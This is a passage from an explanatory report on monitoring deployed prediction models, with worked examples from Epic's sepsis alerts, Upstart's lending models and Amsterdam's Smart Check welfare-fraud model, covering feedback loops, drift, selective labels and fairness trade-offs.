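The reviewers also need a fixed definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits and found sepsis in 2.9%, 2.0% and 1.2% of them. The AUROC of a newer version of the model ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition. If a hospital changed its definition partway through the period shown on a chart, the model would seem to improve or deteriorate suddenly.

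Michigan had the authority to act and did so within weeks, but it depended on nurses to notice the problem and complain. Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, write that hospitals have long relied on such complaints by default. Complaints can reveal problems that no accuracy figure would show, such as an alert that arrives at the wrong moment. But making them adds work for busy clinicians, and patients may be harmed before anyone reports a fault. Davis and colleagues suggest that hospitals also watch for planned changes that could affect their models. Administrators knew in advance about one such change, the cancellation of elective surgery.

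### The model since 2020

Michigan later turned the alerts back on, and they ran on the original model until the hospital replaced it in late 2024. Epic had released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients' data. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures and compares the two versions over 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems.

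The new version was better at every site. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. When thresholds were set so that each version caught 60% of sepsis cases, the new version's precision was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the original. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few.

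Even these results depend on whether researchers evaluate one score per patient or every score. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested a general form of the second version, without local training, at three hospitals. The AUROC was 0.86 and the precision 14.5% when they used one score per patient, but these fell to 0.62 and 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one, when they evaluated the scores hour by hour, as clinicians would see them. The per-patient figures are higher partly because that method uses the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, and nobody can identify those hours in advance.

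Many hospitals mute a patient's alerts for several hours after the first one. With an eight-hour mute, the hourly AUROC in Tuttle and colleagues' data fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing. Patients who later developed sepsis had often triggered an early false alert, and the mute then blocked the correct alerts that followed. Muting alerts to reduce the burden on nurses can therefore also remove the most useful warnings.

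### How a prevented case becomes a false alarm

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients would develop sepsis if the model gave no warnings. The model flags 80 of these patients and 120 others. Staff treat everyone it flags, and the treatment prevents sepsis in half of the 80.

| | Without warnings | With warnings and treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, develop sepsis | 80 | 40 |
| Flagged, do not develop sepsis | 120 | 160 |
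| Not flagged, develop sepsis | 20 | 20 |
| Not flagged, do not develop sepsis | 780 | 780 |
| Measured precision | 80/200 = 40% | 40/200 = 20% |
| Measured sensitivity | 80/100 = 80% | 40/60 = 67% |

The warnings have spared 40 people from sepsis, but the model looks worse on the dashboard. If better treatment prevented 72 of the 80 cases, measured precision would be 4% and sensitivity 29%. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect on a published hospital model by adding treatments that prevented some of the recorded outcomes. As the treatments became more frequent and more effective, the model's apparent AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although its predictions did not change.

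A model that really has deteriorated can also have a precision of 20%. If it flags 200 patients, only 40 of whom would develop sepsis, and treatment prevents none of these cases, the hospital has 100 cases of sepsis instead of 60. Among the 800 unflagged patients, 60 develop sepsis instead of 20, so the share who stay free of it falls from 97.5% to 92.5%. Ansari and colleagues show that prevention does not change this share as long as the model influences care only through its alerts. An operator who sees precision fall should therefore check the total number of cases and the outcomes of unflagged patients before concluding that the model has deteriorated. Both checks require patients to be comparable over time, which they were not in the spring of 2020.

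Feedback can also make a model look better than it is. A common definition of sepsis requires an order for a culture (a laboratory test for infection), antibiotics and signs of organ damage. If an alert prompts a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics for a patient whose organ damage has another cause, the record may show sepsis. If that happened to 30 of the 120 false alarms in the example, measured precision would rise from 20% to 35%. Wong and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that such changes in behaviour may have inflated their own results, and write that the problem has "no standard solution". They are somewhat reassured that recorded sepsis rates stayed near their historical level when the new version arrived. But the older version was already prompting treatment in the historical period, and prevented cases could offset extra diagnoses.

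### Retraining on affected records

Engineers often retrain a model on recent records when its precision falls. In the example, those records contain 200 flagged patients, 40 of whom developed sepsis. If the model's inputs don't distinguish these patients from one another, it will estimate their risk at 20%, although their risk without treatment is 40%. If the hospital sends alerts only for risks above 30%, the retrained model will no longer flag such patients, staff will no longer treat them early, and the number who develop sepsis will return to 80 in 200.

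The usual test before launch would not reveal the mistake, because engineers would check the new model against other records from the same period. Such patients also had a sepsis rate of 20% in those records, so the predictions would match. Davis and colleagues describe monitoring systems that trigger an update when performance falls, but where treatment works well, these systems could trigger the wrong update.

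*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite case, in which a prediction causes the outcome it predicts. In its hypothetical hospital, only patients with at least a 10% chance of survival are offered ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model gives certain transplant patients a 9% chance, so they don't receive ECMO, and they die. The next version of the model, trained on these deaths, puts such patients' chance at 0%. Measured accuracy improves with each round, even if ECMO has advanced enough that some of these patients could now survive.

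### Remedies and their costs

Withholding some alerts at random gives the clearest evidence. If the hospital hides 100 alerts and staff give those patients no early treatment, about 40 will develop sepsis, which gives an estimate of the true precision of 40% with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. With the alerts, only about 20 would have developed it, so withholding them causes about 20 additional cases of sepsis. The hospital would also have to repeat the measurement to detect later changes. Ansari and colleagues object that withholding alerts becomes hard to justify once clinicians rely on a tool as part of standard care.

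A hospital can avoid most of this drawback before launch by running the model silently, so that clinicians don't see its scores. Dutta and colleagues used this method, as did Tuttle and colleagues. Silent running gives a sound baseline, but it can't show whether the model still works two years later. Wong and colleagues (2026) would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts.

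Randomisation can also slow the detection of a fault. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) simulates a model that predicts readmission to hospital, where clinicians can book a follow-up appointment for patients at high risk. It compares CUSUM charts based on ordinary records with charts based on randomised appointments. Randomising sped up detection when risk changed among patients with an appointment, but slowed it when risk changed among patients without one, because the ordinary records already contained more of those patients. A chart that ignored feedback was the fastest to raise an alarm when the whole population changed, partly because the model's launch had already lowered measured precision. It was among the slowest in some other settings.

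Another remedy is to check only predictions made before treatment. Kamran and colleagues did this for the original sepsis model, using 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan from 2018 to 2020. They took an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test used when doctors suspect sepsis) as a sign that clinicians had already recognised sepsis.

| Predictions included | AUROC | Precision | Sensitivity |
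|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

In the last row, the model did no better than chance, and its precision was about the same as the 4.9% rate of sepsis across all stays. Much of its apparent accuracy came from signs that doctors were already worried. Epic replied in Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the same model with different workflows and reported benefits for patients. The second version does better on this test. Dutta and colleagues found little or no decline when they excluded predictions made after orders for cultures or antibiotics, although under one definition the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate test.

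This check is hard for a model to pass, because a patient's record contains less information so early in a stay. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases at Michigan, signs of treatment came before the patient met the criteria. The check also doesn't remove the feedback effect. In the worked example, all 200 alerts came before treatment, and measured precision still fell to 20%. The check shows whether a warning gives clinicians new information, but estimating how many of the flagged patients would have become ill without treatment still requires a silent model or a correction for treatment.

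Ansari and colleagues offer such a correction. Let E be the change in the overall rate of sepsis that the model causes. In the example the rate falls from 10% to 6%, so E is −4 percentage points. The model flags 20% of patients, and the corrected precision is

measured precision − E/(share flagged) = 20% + 4%/20% = 40%.

To correct sensitivity, the operator adds the prevented cases back to the total number of sepsis cases. Unflagged patients with sepsis are 2% of all patients, and the sepsis rate without the model would be 6% + 4% = 10%, so the corrected sensitivity is 1 − 2%/10% = 80%. Both results match the true values.

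The operator can't observe E and has to estimate it from how many more patients receive treatment and how much the treatment lowers their risk. In this example, treatment reaches an additional 20% of patients and lowers their risk by 20 points on average, so E is 4 points. If the operator wrongly believed that treatment lowered risk by only 10 points, the corrected precision would be 30%, and a sound model would still seem to have declined. Such errors are likely because doctors treat the sickest patients first, which can make a good treatment look weak in the records. Adding treatment to the model as an input doesn't solve the problem, since the model may simply learn that patients on antibiotics are at higher risk. The correction also assumes one prediction per patient, but the Epic model produces a new score several times an hour, so hospitals can't yet apply the correction directly.

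Feng and colleagues favour a less demanding method for their readmission example. Their chart tests whether predicted risks are too extreme in any group of patients, given the treatment each patient received. It works with ordinary records and needs no estimate of how likely each patient was to be treated, but it assumes the records contain everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. Ansari and colleagues note that the method can raise an alarm without showing how large the decline is.

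Hospitals can also measure patient outcomes directly, which is the closest they can get to measuring impact. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a 2024 meta-analysis, pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where emergency departments used sepsis alerts. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* summarises a study of another system, TREWS, in which mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. Clinicians may respond differently to patients with different chances of survival, which weakens that comparison.

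Outcomes also have many causes. Deaths may fall because of the season or a new treatment, or stay level because staff ignore accurate alerts. Better detection can also lower the death rate without saving anyone. If 20 of 100 patients with sepsis die, and alerts lead doctors to diagnose 50 more patients with mild sepsis who would have survived anyway, the death rate falls from 20% to 13%. Dutta and colleagues raise this concern about a before-and-after study of the Epic model. The study reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital.

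A trial that randomly assigns whole wards or hospitals to use the system would deal with most of these problems. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend such trials but warn that they are expensive and can take years, by which time the patients and the model may both have changed. Two large evaluations of Epic's second version were published in early 2026, but neither measured its effect on deaths.

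## Online lending at Upstart: outcomes that arrive months late

A lender may wait months or years to learn whether a borrower will repay, whereas a hospital usually learns within days whether a patient has developed sepsis. Upstart, a US company founded in 2012, uses AI models to approve and price personal, car and home loans for more than 100 banks and credit unions. Upstart is the main operator because it builds and recalibrates the models, but the lenders can adjust their lending programmes.

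More than 90% of loans at Upstart go through without human intervention. Few front-line users see individual decisions and can complain about them, as Michigan's nurses could when they received too many sepsis alerts. The company therefore depends heavily on its measurements.

### From a predicted default to an interest rate

Upstart (2023) explains that its model estimates the chances of loss and of early repayment for each month of each loan. Higher predicted losses lead to higher interest rates and fewer approvals. A simplified one-year loan shows why. Suppose a lender wants to earn 4% on average, and a borrower who defaults repays nothing. If p is the probability of default, the lender needs an interest rate that satisfies

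(1 − p) × (1 + interest rate) = 1.04.

| Applicant | Default risk, normal economy | Rate needed | Default risk, 40% higher | Rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 5% | 9.5% | 7% | 11.8% |
| Riskier | 20% | 30.0% | 28% | 44.4% |

If the lender caps its rates at 36%, it will reject the riskier applicant when the economy worsens. The safer applicant still gets an offer, but at a higher rate, and may turn it down. Rejections and declined offers both lower the conversion rate, the share of applications that become loans.

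### Waiting for defaults

Upstart says that a default comes three to five months after the borrower first falls behind, and that a borrower may pay on time for a year or more before that. In its *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator, Upstart forecast that several groups of personal loans would fall short of their target returns: those made from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2024, and those made in the fourth quarter of 2024. The figures were for June 2026, so some results were still forecasts about three years after the loans began. Defaults may not explain the whole shortfall, because borrowers who repay early also pay less interest.

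A lender that waited for defaults before raising its rates could keep making underpriced loans for months. Upstart's models therefore also use late payments, and estimate how likely a borrower is to move from each stage of delinquency to the next. Suppose 20 of 1,000 borrowers normally miss a payment each month, and half of those later default. If 30 miss a payment one month, the lender can expect 15 defaults instead of 10 and can raise its rates immediately.

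The early signal is less reliable than the final outcome. If borrowers behave independently, chance alone produces 30 or more missed payments about one month in 50. A lender tracking 50 groups of this size would see such a rise in at least one group about two months in three. The link between late payments and defaults can also change. If the 10 extra borrowers were late because an employer delayed their wages, they might all catch up, and the lender would have raised its rates unnecessarily.

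### The Upstart Macro Index

In 2021 almost every type of borrower repaid better than usual, and by mid-2022 almost every type was doing worse. To measure how much of such a change came from the economy, Upstart began publishing the Upstart Macro Index (UMI) in March 2023. The index compares the defaults expected under current economic conditions with a fixed baseline, the company's estimate of the long-run average. A reading of 1.25 means the economy is making defaults 25% more common than that average.

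Borrowers change along with the economy, which makes it difficult to separate the effects of the two. Upstart (2026) describes how it does this. Its model uses thousands of details about borrowers and loans, as well as calendar time, so Upstart can keep the borrowers fixed and change only the date. Suppose the model predicts 580 defaults among 10,000 borrowers under baseline conditions, and 812 among the same borrowers under this month's conditions. The index is then 812/580 = 1.4.

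This works only if the model's inputs capture the differences between borrowers that affect default. If a new advertising channel attracted people with less secure jobs, and nothing in the data reflected that, their extra defaults would raise the index as if the economy had worsened. The index also covers only Upstart's personal loans, and it averages across groups of borrowers. In late 2025 it was about 1.2 or 1.3 for borrowers with low credit scores and considerably higher for some with good scores.

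An operator might also doubt that the baseline of 1.0 still represents normal conditions, because the index has been above it since February 2022. The index peaked at 1.68 in January 2024 and was 1.50 in September 2026. Lenders most need comparisons between two dates, which don't depend on the baseline.

On its podcast *Leaders in Lending*, Upstart gave an example of how to use the index. If a lender priced its loans for an index of 2.0 and the index turns out to be 1.8, defaults should be about 10% lower than expected, even though 1.8 is historically high. Pricing loans for an index that turns out to be too low is more dangerous. The index averaged about 0.8 in 2021 and was in the 1.4s for most of 2025. Loans priced for 0.8 but repaid at 1.4 would have 75% more defaults than expected. A lender that sees the index rise can't undo the loans it has already made, but it can raise rates or lend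 less from then on.

First readings of the index can be wrong. In May 2026 Upstart lowered its reading for March from 1.42 to 1.37, and the next monthly release raised it to 1.38. In July 2026 Upstart stopped these weekly revisions. A published reading now stays fixed unless the company finds an error or makes a major upgrade to the method. The frozen series is a better record of the risk Upstart assumed when it priced loans, but a revised series better estimates actual conditions. An operator should keep both, because the gap between them shows how far to trust the latest reading.

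### When the applicants change

Because the index holds borrowers constant, it does not show whether riskier people have begun to apply. Many lenders track such input drift with the population stability index (PSI). They divide applicants into bands by predicted risk and compare each band's current share with its share in a baseline period:

PSI = the sum over all bands of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share).

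By a common rule, a PSI below 0.1 means that the population is stable. In this example, applicants shift from the low-risk band to the high-risk band, and the lender makes 10,000 loans with the same mix:

| Risk band | Default rate | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution to PSI | Defaults before | Defaults after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% | 50% | 40% | 0.022 | 100 | 80 |
| Medium | 6% | 30% | 30% | 0 | 180 | 180 |
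| High | 15% | 20% | 30% | 0.041 | 300 | 450 |
| Total | | 100% | 100% | 0.063 | 580 | 710 |

The PSI of 0.063 counts as stable, but the overall default rate rises from 5.8% to 7.1%, an increase of 22%. The formula measures how far the shares have moved, but not in which direction or how much a default costs. If the shares moved back from 40, 30 and 30% to 50, 30 and 20%, the PSI would again be 0.063, although defaults would fall.

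Concept drift can raise defaults just as much without changing the PSI. If the shares stayed at 50, 30 and 20% but a weaker economy raised every band's default rate by 22%, the lender would have about the same 710 defaults and a PSI of zero. The UMI would rise by 22%, whereas it would stay the same in the first case, where the shares changed. A lender that displays both measures can tell the two causes apart. It should also display expected defaults, which depend on both the mix of applicants and the state of the economy.

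The 0.1 rule also ignores the number of applicants. With ten bands and only 90 applicants, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.1, so a small lender that follows the rule will get false alarms. A large lender will miss real changes, because with three bands and 10,000 applicants, a PSI of 0.063 is below the threshold but hundreds of times the average that chance would produce.

### Fewer approvals in the summer of 2025

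Upstart introduced Model 22, a new version of its underwriting model, in early May 2025. The conversion rate rose from 19% in the first quarter to 23.9% in the second, and the company attributed most of the increase to the new model. In July and August the UMI climbed by almost 0.2. In response, Upstart's models approved fewer applicants, set higher interest rates and sometimes reduced loan sizes, and the conversion rate fell to 20.6% in the third quarter.

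The number of loans still grew by 15% from the previous quarter, to about 428,000, because applications had grown by more than 30%. An operator who charted only the number of loans would have seen healthy growth. At the earlier conversion rate, the same applications would have produced about 497,000 loans, or 69,000 more. This estimate is rough because Upstart's marketing had also begun to reach people who were somewhat less likely to qualify. Some of those who didn't get a loan probably borrowed elsewhere, so the effect on applicants is harder to estimate than the effect on Upstart's business.

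Upstart's executives did not entirely agree about what had happened. In the *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), Dave Girouard, then the chief executive, called the episode a "speed bump". He conceded that the model was "maybe overreacting" but insisted that "the model is always right" and that "we don't overrule the model". Paul Gu, then the chief technology officer, said that with hindsight the episode might have been "a bit of a false negative", meaning that the model had rejected people it should have approved. He attributed part of the model's response to sampling error, because Upstart's borrowers are a small sample of the US population.

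Upstart controlled its models throughout, so leaving the stricter settings in place was its own decision. Gu said on the call that the company was "knowingly making a choice" to be more conservative. Upstart then changed how it calibrates the models to the economy. Gu expected this to halve the unwanted monthly variation in conversion, but didn't explain the techniques.

Averaging several months of data is a common way to reduce such variation, but it delays the response to real changes. Suppose the true index jumps from 1.4 to 1.6 and stays there. A three-month average would be 1.47 after one month, 1.53 after two and 1.6 after three. Loans priced at 1.47 would have about 9% more defaults than expected. Girouard argued that a model that overreacts is better than one that underreacts. That may be true for the investors who own the loans, but overreacting also harms some applicants who would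 have repaid.

A later change to the index adds to the doubt about the summer's signal. In February 2026 Upstart began dating partial charge-offs (debts that a lender partly writes off) from the borrower's first missed payments, and recalculated past values. Under the new method, the index had generally declined over the previous nine months, which include the summer of 2025. Some of the summer's increase may have come from how the index dated losses, though Upstart called the effect of the change modest, and a general decline can include a temporary rise.

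Outside analysts were less satisfied than the company. American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025) reports that Upstart originated $2.9 billion in loans, less than the $3.3 billion analysts expected. John Hecht of the investment bank Jefferies found the explanation "confusing" and out of line with the overall market. David Scharf of Citizens Bank thought such misreadings raised questions about how different Upstart's model was from its competitors'. The shares opened 14.8% lower the next day and closed 9.7% lower.

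In April 2026 an investor sued Upstart, alleging in Rosen Law Firm's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026) that Model 22 frequently overreacted to bad economic signals and that executives overstated its accuracy. The allegations come from a party with a financial interest in the case, and much of the complaint relies on the company's own statements. According to Bloomberg Government's *Lending Platform Upstart Sued Again Over AI Performance on Risks* (2026), it was at least the second securities suit over Upstart's risk algorithms. An earlier complaint from May 2022, which the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse summarises, alleges nearly the opposite fault, that the model could not adequately account for factors such as interest rates.

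Upstart's lending recovered in 2026, with loan originations up 50% in the second quarter, according to PYMNTS's *Upstart Loan Originations Jump 50% as It Preps Bank Launch* (2026). In November, however, the company cut its revenue forecast for the year from $1.4 billion to $1.35 billion, according to StockStory's *Upstart (NASDAQ:UPST) posts better-than-expected sales in Q3 2026, stock soars* (2026). Gu, by then the chief executive, said the economy was putting pressure on the near-term outlook. Readers can't directly compare the newer conversion rates with the 2025 rates of 23.9% and 20.6%, because Upstart redefined the measure in the fourth quarter of 2025 and recalculated the earlier figures.

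### Applicants whose outcomes nobody sees

Upstart defended its caution by pointing to the strong performance of its loans. This evidence can't show whether the caution was necessary, because Upstart can't observe whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Researchers call this problem selective labels.

Suppose a model rejects 10,000 applicants because it predicts that 25% of them would default, when only 12% would. The lender's dashboard shows only the approved loans, which may be performing exactly as predicted. Ordinary monitoring can therefore miss that a model is too cautious, although it would eventually show that a model was too lenient, because the risky borrowers it approved would default. It can also miss differences in error between groups of applicants if those errors are mostly wrongful rejections. Loan pricing also has a feedback effect, since a higher interest rate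 can itself make a loan harder to repay.

In Upstart's *Q4 and Full Year 2025 Earnings Call* (2026), Gu described a partial remedy, Model 25, which learns partly from past applicants who took similar loans from other lenders. On Upstart's own loans, its two latest models together added about one percentage point to its measure of accuracy. On loans from other lenders, Gu said, the gain was more than 100 times as large. These are the company's own figures, but a large gain is plausible because earlier models had little evidence about such borrowers. The remedy doesn't help with applicants whom every lender rejected. Applicants who borrowed elsewhere may also have had different interest rates, which affect whether people repay.

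Approving a small random sample of rejected applicants would give more direct evidence. If the lender in the example approved 200 of the 10,000 at random, each would represent 50 people, by the same reasoning as in the falls clinic's log of random decisions. About 24 would default, giving an estimate of 12% with a standard error of 2.3 percentage points, which is precise enough to show that the prediction of 25% was wrong. If the true rate were 22%, the standard error would be about 3 points, so the lender would need a much larger sample to detect the mistake.

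If each default cost $1,500, the 24 defaults would cost $36,000, minus the interest the other borrowers paid. The lender would also be giving loans to people who were likely to default according to its own model, and defaulting would damage their credit records. It could reduce the harm by sampling only applicants just below the approval cut-off, but it would then learn little about the rest. The results would still take months to arrive. For the summer of 2025, the most useful sample would be a few loans approved and priced at the June settings. Repayments on those loans would help show whether the extra caution was justified.

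### What bank supervisors expect

For 15 years the main US guidance on monitoring bank models was SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter of April 2011. It included ongoing monitoring and the comparison of predictions with outcomes among the core parts of checking a model. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other bank regulators, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

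Under the new guidance, banks should fit their monitoring to each model's complexity, purpose and exposure, according to RegAlert's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They should also oversee models they buy from outside companies, which would include Upstart's. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the FDIC as saying the guidance sets no "enforceable standards" and that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", so RegAlert goes too far in describing these as requirements. A bank therefore has considerable freedom to choose its own measures and alert thresholds.

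Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026) notes that the guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents but covers other AI models. The guidance would therefore apply to a bank's use of a conventional credit-scoring model, but not to the language models Upstart has begun using in phone calls to verify applicants' details. Credit unions, which also lend through Upstart, have a separate regulator.

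Upstart has applied for a national bank charter. *Who loses when Upstart becomes its own lender?* (Pape, 2026) reports that the new bank would become the primary originator of Upstart's loans, displacing the banks that are now the lenders of record. The company that builds the model would then also be the main lender. Upstart's total assets were about $3.2 billion in June 2026, roughly a tenth of the size at which the regulators consider their guidance most relevant.

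## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model: errors that moved between groups

An overall figure such as a default rate can hide errors that mostly affect one group. Amsterdam tried to measure and prevent such errors in Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city began designing it in 2019, the year the public learned that the Dutch government had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Most of those parents were migrants or migrants' children.

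Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, examined Smart Check with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the story, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the method and figures. European privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so the reporters sent code to city officials, who ran it on the real data and returned the totals (Lighthouse Reports, *The Limits of Ethical AI*).

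The city's welfare department operated the model, under Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs. The model's front-line users were enforcement staff, who checked each flagged application before a full investigation began. Investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes, and payments may be late in the meantime. More than half of the city's investigations of applications find no wrongdoing.

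### How the model chose applications

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how much each piece of information adds to a score. It used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and also postal codes, which can indicate a person's ethnic background. The model flagged any application with a score above 0.56.

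The city wanted to conduct fewer investigations and find errors in a larger share of them. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that recipients must repay any excess benefits, so an early check can spare them a debt.

The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations, which caused two problems. First, the labels recorded whether a caseworker had judged an application "investigation-worthy", which the city admitted was open to interpretation. If caseworkers had been too suspicious of one group, the model could reproduce that bias and still look accurate. Second, the past cases were unlike ordinary applications. More than half carried the label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

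### Four measures of unfairness

A wrongful flag, or false positive, is a flag on an application that did not need investigating. Lighthouse Reports compared groups on four measures, with these results for the city's original model:

| Measure | Calculation | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | Flagged ÷ all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged ÷ all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
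| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ all flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three measures, but its false discovery rate was worse for Dutch applicants, meaning that a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often a mistake.

The measures depend on each other. The false positive share equals the share flagged times the false discovery rate, so for Dutch applicants it is 34.6% × 39.6% = 13.7%. If two groups have the same false positive share but the model flags one of them more often, their false discovery rates must differ. If one group submits more applications that need investigating, no model that makes wrongful flags can equalise all four measures. A more accurate model can still narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the trade-off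 when it writes that reducing one kind of bias always increases another.

Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share, which spreads the burden of wrongful investigations evenly across groups. This measure is also easier to monitor, because the city can calculate it by checking only flagged applications. Calculating the false positive rate also requires knowing which unflagged applications were sound, the same problem of selective labels that lenders face.

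### Correcting the first bias

The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

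The city then ran the same test on its caseworkers, which gave it a baseline for the model. Agencies rarely do this before introducing a model. The caseworkers showed the opposite bias to the model's and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the bias by nationality, the developers used reweighting, which makes some past cases count more than others in training. Suppose the records contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of them worth investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them worth investigating. The developers could count each of the 40 as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83, so that both groups have about 50. They would adjust the remaining cases in the opposite direction. The model is then less likely to treat characteristics common among non-Western applicants as signs that a case is worth investigating.

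On the old applications, this almost eliminated the difference in false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially. The gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants also grew substantially, and the city had not checked for bias against parents.

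A correction can close one gap between the groups while widening another, as the table's figures show. Among 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, the original model flagged 530, 177 of them wrongly. Suppose a correction removes 80 of these flags, 40 of them wrongful, and leaves the Dutch figures unchanged. The model now wrongly flags 137 of the 1,000, or 13.7%, the same as the Dutch figure. But the false discovery rate for non-Dutch applicants falls to 137/450 = 30.4%, so that gap widens from 6 points to 9. The other 40 removed flags were correct, and some of those applicants might later have to repay benefits.

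*Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) warns that adjusting a finished system to satisfy one fairness measure often has little practical effect and can worsen the disparity. It recommends looking for the cause in earlier choices, such as what the model predicts and which data it learns from. In Amsterdam, that would have meant examining the caseworkers' labels. Such searches take time, though. After a civil rights group raised concerns about Upstart's lending model in 2020, the search for a less discriminatory alternative took so long that Upstart updated the model before investigators finished.

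### The live pilot

In 2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, but the city dates it from April to July in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms.

The bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating.

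Flags probably increased because a much larger share of applications needed investigating in the training data than in ordinary use. Suppose a model catches 60% of the applications that need investigating and wrongly flags 25% of the rest. If 500 of 1,000 applications need investigating, it makes 300 correct flags and 125 wrongful ones. If only 70 do, it makes 42 correct flags and about 233 wrongful ones, so 85% of its flags are mistakes. A threshold that worked on the training data would therefore be much too low for ordinary applications. Lighthouse Reports thinks this probably happened and that the city could easily have fixed it by raising the threshold.

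The reversal between groups is harder to explain, and Lighthouse Reports did not identify its cause. One possibility is input drift. Suppose the model wrongly flags only two kinds of legitimate application, those from people with several addresses and those from people with complicated assets, and that no one has both.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Several addresses, old applications | 10% | 20% |
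| Complicated assets, old applications | 20% | 10% |
| Wrongly flagged by a model that flags everyone with several addresses | 10% | 20% |
| Wrongly flagged by a corrected model that flags half of each kind | 15% | 15% |
| The same corrected model, if only 10% of new non-Dutch applicants have several addresses | 15% | 10% |

The corrected model is balanced only for the old mix of applications, so the bias reverses when the mix changes. An operator could look for a change in the mix by charting how common each characteristic is in each group.

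According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' first screening during the pilot. According to the Pulitzer Center, however, a person reviewed each application alongside the model. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city could see that the model was biased but could not tell whether caseworkers would have done better with the same applicants.

### Small groups and chance differences

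Some of the reversal could also be chance. Suppose there are 100 people in each of two groups, and the model wrongly flags 20% of one and 30% of the other. If n is the number of people in each group, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.2 × 0.8/n + 0.3 × 0.7/n) = √(0.37/100) = 0.061, or 6.1 percentage points.

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the measured gap.

| People in each group | Measured gap | 95% interval |
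|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 points | −9 to 29 |
| 100 | 10 points | −2 to 22 |
| 400 | 10 points | 4 to 16 |
| 1,600 | 10 points | 7 to 13 |

With 100 people in each group, the gap could be zero or 20 points. An operator should treat that result as inconclusive, because labeling it "no significant difference" on a dashboard would suggest that the model has been shown to be fair. Halving the width of the uncertainty interval takes four times as many people.

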